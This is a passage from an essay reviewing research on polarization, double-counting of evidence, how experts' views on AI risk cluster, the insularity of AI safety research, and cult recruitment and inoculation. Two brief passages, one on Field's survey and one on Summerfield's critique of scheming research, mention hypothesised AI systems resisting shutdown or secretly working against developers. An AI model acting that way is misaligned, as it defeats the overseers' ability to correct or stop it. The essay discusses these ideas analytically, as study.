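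Guess and Coppock think the original experiment had a more basic problem. Every student read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show what effect the evidence had. In their own, larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to different mixtures, including two studies on the same side. Each additional study against deterrence lowered people's belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale among those who began with moderate views, and by about 0.3 points among those who began with extreme ones. Among conservatives, the drop was half a point. Their subgroup checks found only one hint of backlash, in a different experiment on gun control, among people who said the issue mattered little to them, and it was weak enough to be chance.

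People can think a study is badly done and still move towards its conclusion, just as a reader following Bayes' rule can distrust a warning and still become a little more worried.

### Arguments against what people care about most

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found attitude polarization in 2006 using impassioned arguments from real interest groups, said that earlier experiments had failed to find it because they were too tame to provoke anybody. People might become more extreme only when someone attacks a belief they care deeply about.

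In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) tested for polarization under conditions meant to favor it. They asked people to name a political issue they cared about deeply and say where they stood. They then used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write arguments tailored to each person's answer. Participants named 66 topics, and in the first experiment their average certainty was 97 out of 100.

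| Experiment | People | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Short arguments for their view, against it, or both | No polarization, and slightly less certainty in one condition |
| 2 | 1,137 | The same, a week after first stating their view | No change in strength of view, slightly less certainty |
| 3 | About 2,000 | A passionate but civil paragraph against their view, or an unrelated text | Strength of view fell by half a point on a seven-point scale |
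| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph against their view, or an unrelated text | More willing to defend the view and to bear costs for it |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil paragraph, a hostile one, or an unrelated text | Civil: less willing to defend the view. Hostile: more willing to bear costs for it, no change in willingness to defend it |

Participants in the first two experiments resisted opposing arguments. In the first, about 25% of responses to opposing arguments were disparaging, compared with 9% of responses to friendly ones. Yet even the people Velez and Liu had told not to worry about whether the arguments were accurate didn't polarize. In the third experiment, the people who knew the most about politics softened their views the most, although theorists had expected them to resist the most.

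The results changed when the arguments were rude. One participant who favoured free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". In both experiments, people who read paragraphs like this became more willing to make sacrifices for their position, by about 0.2 points.

That finding is less secure than the absence of polarization in the first three experiments. Velez and Liu changed their measures between the third and fourth experiments because so many people had given the highest answer on the old ones. Only the fifth experiment compares civil and hostile arguments on the same scale. Willingness to bear costs rose by 0.20 points after a hostile argument and by 0.09 after a civil one, and chance could account for the difference. The new measures also included what people would do for their view, such as defending it in a public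 interview, and someone who has just read an insult may want to fight back without being any surer that they are right.

Reading the other side is therefore fairly safe for a researcher. Someone who is optimistic or pessimistic about AI will probably become slightly less so after reading a careful case for the opposite view. If they read only mockery of their own side, they may become more committed to it and think they have heard the other side's case.

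### What like-minded groups do

Group polarization is a separate effect with better evidence behind it. When members of a like-minded group talk, they end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with.

In 1961, James Stoner, a student at MIT, found that groups accepted worse odds after a discussion than their members had on their own. He gave people a set of dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that might fail, and asked what chance of success would justify the risk. Psychologists first called this the "risky shift", but on some dilemmas groups became more cautious instead. Discussion moved groups further in the direction their members already leaned. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in attitudes. French students began with a high opinion of President de Gaulle and a low opinion of Americans,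 and discussion strengthened both.

Groups also become more extreme outside the laboratory. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017), a review, cites studies in which juries moved towards harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating, and panels of judges took more extreme courses of action than their initial preferences would suggest. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the answers people gave privately afterwards.

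Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that the group's pool of arguments is one-sided. Suppose six people each know three arguments for a view and one against, and no two people know the same argument. Everyone starts at even odds, and each argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of its side. Before they talk, each person has two more arguments for the view than against it, so their odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and they are 69% confident. If they share all their arguments, each person has twelve more for than against, so the odds are about 130 to 1 and everyone is over 99% confident.

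Nobody in this example has made a mistake. If the arguments are separate pieces of evidence, and nobody chose them for the side they support, the group should be more confident than its members were. If all six had known the same four arguments, though, the discussion should have changed nothing. Real groups are closer to this second case than they might realise, because they tend to discuss information that everyone already has, often at the expense of something important that only one member knows. One reason, according to Bang and Frith, is that people seem more competent to us when they tell us what we already know.

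The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold the admired view at least as firmly as their peers do. When they learn that others are as brave, worried or level-headed as they are, they move a little further in that direction to keep their standing. In some experiments, people shifted after learning others' positions without hearing any reasons. Daniel Isenberg reviewed this research in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

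Both could affect a group of AI researchers. Colleagues who worry about AI will share their reasons for worry with each other. Someone whose estimate of doom is 20% may feel complacent among colleagues who say 50%, and hysterical among optimists.

### When discussion doesn't polarize

Some discussions make people's opinions more moderate. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers recruit a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts. *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion* (Souma, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 21 such projects. Opinions moved towards moderation more often than towards the extremes, though members of a group tended to become somewhat more alike.

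Rules of discussion may do more than mixed membership to keep groups from polarizing. Mixed membership plausibly helps, because a group with no majority view has nothing to amplify and members with different backgrounds bring different arguments. But in Finnish experiments that Souma and colleagues cite, polarization depended more on whether groups had rules for deliberating than on whether their members agreed beforehand. This would be good news for AI research groups, which can adopt rules more easily than replace staff.

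The evidence is less clear on which rules help. Souma and colleagues had 128 Japanese students discuss, in groups of four, where to dispose of soil removed after the Fukushima nuclear accident. They told half the groups to refute opposing opinions and the other half to think through the pros and cons together. The cooperative groups were happier with their decisions, but their members' opinions changed no differently from those in the other groups. With 16 groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

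Diversity also has drawbacks. Bang and Frith note that people find it harder to judge the reliability of someone unlike them, and may rely instead on how confidently or how long that person talks. Small groups also tend to weight every member's opinion equally, even when some members know much more than others.

### Counting one argument three times

Even people who want only the truth can become too confident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a certain training method will produce a deceptive model. A colleague argues that it will, and she judges the argument's likelihood ratio to be 3. Over the next week, two more colleagues give her the same argument.

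If she treats the three conversations as independent evidence, she multiplies by 3 each time:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9, or 3 to 1

She is now 75% confident. But suppose all three colleagues got the argument from the same blog post and simply repeated it. Then she has heard one argument, and should multiply once:

1/9 × 3 = 3/9, or 1 to 3

This gives 25%. The claim has gone from probably false to probably true only because she didn't ask where her colleagues had heard it.

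Repetition can be evidence. If the second and third colleagues each checked the argument and would have mentioned any flaw they found, their agreement should raise her confidence. If each check has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1/9 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75/9, a probability of 43%. The right probability therefore depends on what the colleagues did before they agreed, and she can ask them.

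The same problem limits what a large group can add. Suppose that a number of people, n, give equally reliable estimates, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Averaging the estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three people are worth 1.5 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number is worth more than 2. Bang and Frith show the same levelling-off in a simulation. They add that asking people to work separately doesn't prevent it if those people have had the same training and read the same things.

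In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated a whole population making this mistake. The agents all began undecided about a single claim. They received occasional evidence from the world, told their neighbours when they became confident, and updated by Bayes' rule as if every report were independent. They had no wishes about the answer, yet some populations ended up with a few agents almost certain the claim was true and others almost certain it was false. This never happened when agents with a fixed level of trust in their sources saw the same evidence but didn't talk to each other.

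It happened more often when Hahn and colleagues' agents trusted a source less after it disagreed with them, and even more often in larger networks. Judging sources this way is reasonable for one person on one occasion, but when people also count the same evidence twice, it helps separate them into camps that distrust each other. Real people can notice that two friends are repeating the same article, which the agents couldn't do.

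### How beliefs about AI cluster

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn a badly behaved system off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. On a five-point scale of agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs", safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9.

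The clusters don't show that groups have pushed their members to extremes, because the beliefs also support each other logically. For example, a system with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off. The respondents also had some common ground. Of the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated.

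Field's main conclusion is that sceptics often don't know the safety literature. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. And a sceptic could make a similar argument about the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

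The sample has limits too. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. About ten respondents (9%) were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the survey. If they learned the subject together, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be.

Field also gave each participant one of four texts, ranging from a vivid account of the near future to a magazine article that didn't mention human extinction. Opinions shifted slightly, though not clearly, towards concern, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so each text had about twenty readers, too few to detect a small effect.

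*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a much larger analysis, suggests what the clusters disagree about. It used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find where they first differed.

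On existential risk, 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, are a typical pair. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

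This is more hopeful than a conflict between incompatible values, because research can sometimes settle causal questions and time settles forecasts. An earlier months-long structured debate between the camps also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. But Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said on one podcast, not why they believed it. A speaker could reach a conclusion out of loyalty and still defend it with causal claims.

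Their data also include an example of how repetition can mislead a regular listener. Twelve speakers argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans, and ten argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. It would be more accurate to remember one argument on each side than twelve warnings and ten reassurances, and then to ask whether any of the speakers had a separate reason for believing their conclusion.

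### Which arguments people find

A pool of arguments could mislead even if every argument in it were sound and independent, because its contents depend on which arguments people looked for. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, makes this case in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He took the risk seriously and put the chance of doom at around 10%, but distrusted estimates of 80%. He thought that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't.

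Sempere's explanation works even if everyone is honest. People who find the case for AI doom silly usually go off to do something else, while those who find it convincing may spend a career on it. After a decade, the believers have answers to every common objection, while each new sceptic arrives with a half-formed one and loses the argument. A fair-minded observer would see the believers win repeatedly. Sempere compares this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on refuting it.

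Suppose a year of full-time work produces one plausible argument for either side of a question, whether or not that side is right. After twenty years of work on one side and two on the other, a reader will find twenty arguments for the first and two for the second. These totals would be the same whichever side was right, so they are no evidence of which one is. In practice, plausible arguments are probably harder to find for a false claim, so the totals are some evidence. But a reader can't tell how much without knowing how hard each side looked.

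People who replied to Sempere's post raised some reasonable objections. One was that the subject is old enough for the best arguments on both sides to have come out, so extra effort now adds little. Another was that plenty of people have looked for reasons to dismiss the risk, though less thoroughly, and that the wider culture pressures people to dismiss it more than the AI-safety community pressures them to accept it. Sempere also acknowledges that his comparison is limited, since defenders of evolution, who are right, have also built up large collections of answers to their critics.

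The imbalance has probably shrunk since 2023. AI companies are much larger now and employ many people with a reason to develop the optimistic case, which essays such as *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* set out at length. Some selection also favours optimism. A former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* said the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Someone who reads only what AI companies publish therefore also sees a filtered set of arguments.

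### Is AI safety too insular?

Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a field in which the same people fund, review, employ and sometimes date each other. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Many researchers live in or near San Francisco or London and publish on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, rather than in journals. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

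Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They wrote that much of the scheming research came from a small set of overlapping authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near, and who might therefore read too much into a model's behaviour. They wanted more careful experiments because they took the risk seriously.

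Sempere had also noticed that moving to the San Francisco area tended to raise people's estimates of AI risk. He distrusted workshops that took people away from their ordinary lives for long periods, as high-control groups do. He argued that separating people from their usual company makes them more open to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. If so, people changing their minds after moving is weak evidence about AI.

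Insularity also has benefits. Researchers who know each other can share results in a day, while the fastest conferences take about three months to publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Until recently, researchers in the field also had few outsiders to talk to, because most academics dismissed it as a fringe interest.

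The best reply to the charge of groupthink is that people also agree when they know the same things. Geologists agree about continental drift, and they too train together, cite each other and compete for the same grants. Someone who moves to San Francisco and becomes more worried about AI may have given in to social pressure, or may have learned something from people who understand the technology. Both explanations predict the same change of mind, so we can't tell from the change alone which is true.

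People who reached their views by another route are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their careers in mainstream machine learning and now warn that AI could endanger civilisation, which is hard to attribute to years among people who already believed it. But they have read many of the same arguments, so they aren't wholly independent. In the broader AI Impacts survey, half of respondents said 5% or more, so the worry is not confined to one social circle. Still, 5% is well below Nate Soares's figure of over 90%. Anyone defending the higher figure needs to explain what Soares knows that most of those researchers don't, and citing how many of his colleagues agree with him doesn't explain that.

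## How do high-control groups recruit, and who resists?

Sempere distrusted long AI-safety workshops partly because they take people away from their ordinary lives, as high-control groups do. A high-control group regulates much of its members' lives and makes it hard to leave. Most people would call it a "cult", but that word tends to reveal the speaker's opinion. According to *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020), scholars critical of such groups usually write "cult", and sympathetic ones write "new religious movement".

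The best figures on the effects of recruitment workshops come from the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954. Most people who attended one of its workshops never joined.

### Barker's thousand guests

In the 1970s, young people in Europe and America gave up promising careers to sell flowers on the street for Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, and many married strangers Moon had chosen for them. Newspapers called them "Moonies" and said the Church had brainwashed them with techniques that nobody could resist and whose effects nobody could undo. Some frightened parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them prisoner until they renounced the faith.

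In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Eileen Barker (2011), a sociologist at the London School of Economics, describes how she tested the claim that the Unification Church brainwashed its members. A member with a good history degree from Cambridge had asked if she would like to study the Church. It took her about two years to secure her terms, which included independent funding and a list of all the British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in Church centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups of outsiders.

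Barker needed a testable prediction, and *In God's Name* sets out her reasoning. The Church ran residential weekend workshops where it controlled almost all of the guests' surroundings. Guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk to each other without a member listening. Members often went with them even to the bathroom. If this environment were enough to convert people, all the guests should have joined.

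In 1979, Barker tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area. About 90% went no further. The share who joined for more than a week was 10% according to a 1984 review of her book in The Spectator, or 8% according to other accounts of her figures. Under 4% were members two years later. Most of those who joined and then left did so voluntarily, without a deprogrammer. The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter got very similar results from 104 potential converts in the United States.

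These numbers easily refute the newspapers' story because it predicted that everyone would join. Barker's critics replied that no serious person had claimed mind control worked on everybody, just as no doctor claims that a painkiller cures every headache. They also thought 4% was a remarkable yield for one weekend. By their estimate, only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward when called, and those people then returned to their jobs and families instead of becoming full-time missionaries.

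The comparison with Graham is weak evidence of the workshop's effect, because someone who agrees to spend a weekend with an unfamiliar religious group is already more curious than most people in a stadium. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many of the same thousand guests would have joined without the workshop. If 1% would have, the workshop quadrupled the Church's lasting recruits, and if 4% would have, it added none. Barker met a few members who had joined after reading the Church's scripture, without attending a workshop. But nobody chose at random which applicants could attend, so neither side can say how much difference the workshop made. Barker's count shows only that the workshops can't have converted more than about a tenth of their guests, even briefly.

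The evidence for brainwashing also had problems. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that its supporters rarely studied current members and relied heavily on people who had been deprogrammed, and that these people condemned the groups much more strongly than those who had left on their own. In one well-known survey of 426 former members, 70% had been deprogrammed and 44% came from the Unification Church. Deprogrammers may have taught former members to see themselves as victims. Families may also have paid to have members kidnapped and deprogrammed mainly in the worst cases, in which case the harsher accounts would be accurate.

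Barker wasn't neutral either. *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* (Allen, 1998) reports that she and several other leading scholars attended conferences that the Church paid for. In 1995 she admitted that social scientists had sometimes withheld unflattering facts about the movements because they expected people to use those facts to justify deprogramming. Her count is less open to this bias than her general impressions would be, because it is fairly clear whether a person joined.

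### Who joined

Psychological tests that compared converts with the general population found little sign that converts were weak or disturbed, though some clinicians disputed those results. Weakness or disturbance had been a common alternative to brainwashing as an explanation for conversion. The converts Barker studied were disproportionately white, middle-class young people who wanted to make the world better and were often looking for a religious answer to its problems. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that outsiders often ignored how much the teaching itself attracted converts.

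This should worry anyone who thinks intelligence and good intentions protect them. Idealistic graduates are also the people most likely to apply for an AI safety fellowship. Still, thousands of people with the same traits join charities, churches and political parties and come to no harm, so these traits are weak evidence of any one person's risk.

### The cost of leaving

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University who had lived with many religious communes, thought people were looking for brainwashing at the wrong stage. He told Allen that full commitment to a group usually takes months or years and that brainwashing can happen only then. He had seen committed members lose weight and withdraw. They told him about going without sleep and writing confessions that the group rejected as inadequate.

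Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) treats brainwashing as one of several things that can raise the cost of leaving. Other costs are more visible, such as losing one's property, children or every friend. A member who believes that leaving would doom the world also faces a cost, even if nobody threatens them. Zablocki (2005) insists that none of this requires anyone to lose their free will. He uses "free" as an economist would, for a choice on which society imposes no extra cost. In principle, a researcher could measure the cost by asking members what payment would persuade them to leave. If the answer rises from $10,000 one year to $100,000 the next, the cost has gone up.

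A simple calculation shows how such a cost can keep someone in a group they no longer believe in. Suppose that staying is worth 10 to a member if the group is right, and −10 if it is wrong. If she thinks it is right with probability p, then:

value of staying = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If leaving is free, she should go when this value falls below 0, which happens when p drops below 50%. If leaving means a loss of 6, she should stay until the value falls below −6, which happens when p drops below 20%. At 30%, she thinks the group is probably wrong but reasonably stays. She now spends every day among people who are certain the group is right, however, and she would be happier if she agreed with them, which gives her a directional goal in Kunda's sense.

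Other sociologists were unconvinced. David Bromley, who had also studied the Unification Church, called Zablocki's concept vague and untestable. He asked how groups with such different origins could all have discovered the same technique at almost the same time. He pointed to their high turnover, since a group that could make leaving very hard should lose fewer members. Barker told Allen that such groups are worse at keeping people than other social groups. Zablocki said he couldn't prove that brainwashing was the best explanation, only that it deserved testing.

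"Brainwashing" is therefore a poor explanation of why people join, and an unproven one of why they stay. What people would lose by leaving is a more useful explanation of why they stay, and it holds whether or not brainwashing is real. It also applies to organizations that nobody would call cults. Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares when he left Anthropic, and an employee with a mortgage and a work visa would have had more to lose.

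One of Barker's later cases shows how the harm can build up. A woman she calls Amy, from a privileged home, saw an advertisement for yoga classes and found that the teachers also ran schools for orphans and disaster relief. She took more classes and then moved in. The group cut her off from her family and old friends, and separated members who became too close by sending them to different parts of the world. When she expressed doubts, her teachers told her to stop intellectualising and surrender more completely. She eventually went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking, and Barker says that no single moment turned her from an idealist into a terrorist.

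### Three groups near AI research

Some high-control groups have developed close to AI research. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) describes interviews with ten people associated with groups on the edges of the rationalist community. That community formed around LessWrong and the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to think better. Brennan thinks the Sequences implicitly promise readers that they can master this art and join a small elite who will shape humanity's future. Some readers then look for an authority who can make that happen.

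Leverage Research was an independent organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Its staff held "debugging" sessions of six hours or more, in which a trainer took apart another person's beliefs and motives. Some began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that spread between people, and many gradually came to take the occult literally. The organisation split into factions that fought each other with rituals. Interviewees said it had no single villain, and that trainers who broke other people down were having panic attacks themselves.

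Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, Brent Dill, an alleged rapist, borrowed ideas from a role-playing game and taught his followers that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One former member thought this cynicism did more harm than the sexual violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again.

The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists nicknamed after a blogger called Ziz, have been linked to six violent deaths. The criminal cases are unresolved. Federal prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, after a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025, and she could face the death penalty. In late September 2026, the judge was still pressing the two sides to exchange evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's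 lawyers say that agents were trying to detain her and a German companion for "alien smuggling" despite knowing the companion had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged another member with murdering her parents in 2022. The prosecutors don't believe she acted alone (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). Maximilian Snyder allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several members.

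### How the groups went wrong

Interviewees blamed overwhelming stakes for much of what happened. If AI is about to kill everyone, almost any sacrifice that might prevent it can seem worthwhile. One interviewee said that "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot." Dill used the same reasoning on a smaller scale when he convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that no amount of their time or money was therefore too much to spend on him. Large stakes can also make every detail of life seem important. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians thought a gunfight with the police might feel about as serious to them as an argument over the dishes.

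Believing that AI threatens humanity is especially hard on the many people who lack the skills to help through research or policy work. They may join any project that offers them a role, or spend years trying to fix whatever in themselves seems to be holding them back. Brennan thinks this is one reason the groups talked so much about psychology.

Some groups spent a striking amount of time talking. When Brennan asked about daily life, one person remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip meant you would betray your comrades. People from Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and helping someone immigrate. Within Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, were healthier than teams whose members debugged each other's minds. The Center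 for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning, also worked on people's minds, but it mostly tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped techniques that didn't seem to help.

A group working toward an outside goal gets feedback it can't control. Programmers, for example, can see whether their program runs, whatever they think of each other. A ten-hour conversation about someone's hidden motives offers no similar test. If the person denies having the motive, the others can take the denial as further proof.

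Isolation removes another check, because people judge whether an idea is reasonable partly by looking at those around them. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, many people agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but far fewer did so when one other person gave the right answer. Dill kept dissenters from meeting others who agreed with them. When someone objected to his behaviour, he asked several followers about it. If three said he was wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the objector.

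This works even for a leader whom most followers think is wrong. Suppose each of four followers independently has a 25% chance of siding with him. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

So Dill can produce a sincere supporter about two times in three. The objector hears one friend's honest opinion and doesn't know about the three opinions Dill left out.

Leverage became isolated with less planning. Its researchers lived together, which saved money, and mostly dated and socialised with each other. The organisation provided meals and transport and handled their mail. When a debugging session caused a mental health crisis, Leverage arranged the care. Each of these could be kind on its own, but together they meant that a researcher who quit might lose a job, a home, a partner and a therapist at once. Some who left found they could hardly manage outside.

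Secrecy made this worse. Leverage's teams hid their work from each other, so the healthy ones couldn't see what was happening in the others, and some of the unhealthy ones grew paranoid about sabotage. Outsiders also contributed, because Leverage had a bad reputation among rationalists, and its staff got tired of defending it at parties and stopped going. Brennan therefore advises friends of someone in a troubled group to keep up normal conversations and avoid attacking the group. Similarly, Barker saw that when families tried deprogramming, their children often went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

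The Zizians fit the theory of exit costs less well. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the group's beliefs were the main problem, whereas many academics treat a group's beliefs as secondary to threats, lost sleep and isolation. For years, the Zizians had argued for a version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) in which one should always escalate when threatened. Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz before his arrest beyond reading Ziz's blog. If so, no group had made it hard for him to leave. But many people must have read the blog without hurting anyone, so the beliefs can't be a full explanation either.

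### What ten interviews can establish

Brennan's account of who was vulnerable differs from Barker's. Most members of the troubled rationalist groups were in precarious positions, such as being mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. But Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, and he left with skills and a career. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, thinks outcomes often depend on whether a person feels secure enough to push back or leave. This fits Barker's finding that converts had no special weakness of character. A confident person with no savings and nowhere else to live may find it harder to leave than an anxious person who can move in with their parents.

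Brennan's ten interviews are a good source of ideas about what goes wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because the sample is small and there was no systematic comparison group. Benton House and the Center for Applied Rationality provide some comparison, but Brennan already knew how they had turned out. Many start-ups have founders who live together, keep secrets and believe they are changing the world, and most don't end in violence or occult rituals. To find out which features predict harm, researchers would have to list new groups as they form and follow all of them.

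Some of these causes may also be effects. A group that is falling apart has more to discuss, so ten-hour conversations about feelings could result from trouble as well as cause it.

Brennan is a rationalist, and their interviewees included former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These ties brought frank answers from people who distrust outsiders, but they could also make Brennan too gentle with the community or too interested in old quarrels. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan calls their own account of that group speculative. One interviewee thought abusive rationalist groups were just more interesting to read about and doubted that rationalists have more of them than anyone else, but nobody has the numbers to check.

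### Can people be vaccinated against persuasion?

Brainwashing also inspired the best-known method of protecting people from persuasion. After the Korean War, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with their Communist captors, and many Americans blamed brainwashing. The psychologist William McGuire suspected that some prisoners had given in because they had never heard anyone attack their beliefs, and so had no practice defending them. He compared them to people who grow up in a germ-free environment and then catch a disease.

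McGuire's remedy, inoculation, has three steps. First, people receive a warning that someone may attack one of their beliefs, which gives them a reason to prepare. Then they read a weakened version of the attack. Finally, they read or write a refutation of it. They should then find the real attack easier to resist.

In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale:

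| What students read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.6 |
| An attack only | 6.6 |
| Supporting arguments, then an attack | 7.4 |
| Inoculation, then an attack | 10.3 |

The attack alone lowered scores by 6 points. Supporting arguments prevented about 13% of that drop, whereas inoculation prevented about 62%. Further experiments showed that inoculation also helped against arguments the refutation hadn't mentioned, so people weren't simply memorising replies.

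Later studies still found that inoculation worked, but the effects were smaller. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests and found that inoculated people resisted persuasion 0.43 standard deviations better than people who got no preparation. Inoculation also worked better than giving people supporting arguments, though by a smaller margin.

Recent trials mostly teach people to recognise manipulative techniques rather than to defend a particular belief. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating, false choices and emotionally manipulative language. The videos helped people recognise these techniques in six online experiments with about 6,500 participants. The team also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and tested about 22,600 users within a day. Viewers were only about 5 percentage points better at spotting a technique.

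The effect also fades. In five experiments with 11,759 people, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that inoculation by text or video could still work a month later, while the benefit of games wore off sooner. Reminders helped, apparently because people had forgotten what they had learned.

Researchers have argued over whether inoculation makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players had become more likely to call any news false, including true news. Almog Simchon and colleagues later pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. The larger analysis is more convincing, but it still only measures how people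 judge headlines that the researchers had already classified as reliable or unreliable.

Arguments about AI futures have no such answer. A person who learns to spot emotional language will spot it in Coxon's resignation thread, but that doesn't show whether the labs are safe. Inoculation can also protect false beliefs. High-control groups use it this way when they tell recruits in advance that their parents will object, and explain the objection away. The Unification Church's members saw outsiders as satanic, so a worried phone call from home could confirm what the group had taught them.

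A few experiments come closer to testing recruitment. Kurt Braddock (2022) warned people about extremist groups' arguments and refuted some of those arguments before showing them a group's propaganda. Among his 357 participants, this inoculation made the group seem less credible and reduced people's intention to support it. In 2021, Nabil Saleh and colleagues had people play a recruiter for an invented extremist group, and the players got better at recognising manipulative messages. Both results are encouraging, but neither team tracked whether participants later joined a group.

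A trial that did so would need to be large if it used the general public. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 joins a high-control group in a year, and inoculation halves this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each arm of the trial. Among people who had already agreed to attend a workshop like Barker's, where 10% joined, about 430 in each arm would be enough. But either a recruiting organisation would have to cooperate, or researchers would have to reach its guests before the workshop began.

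### Student groups and fellowships

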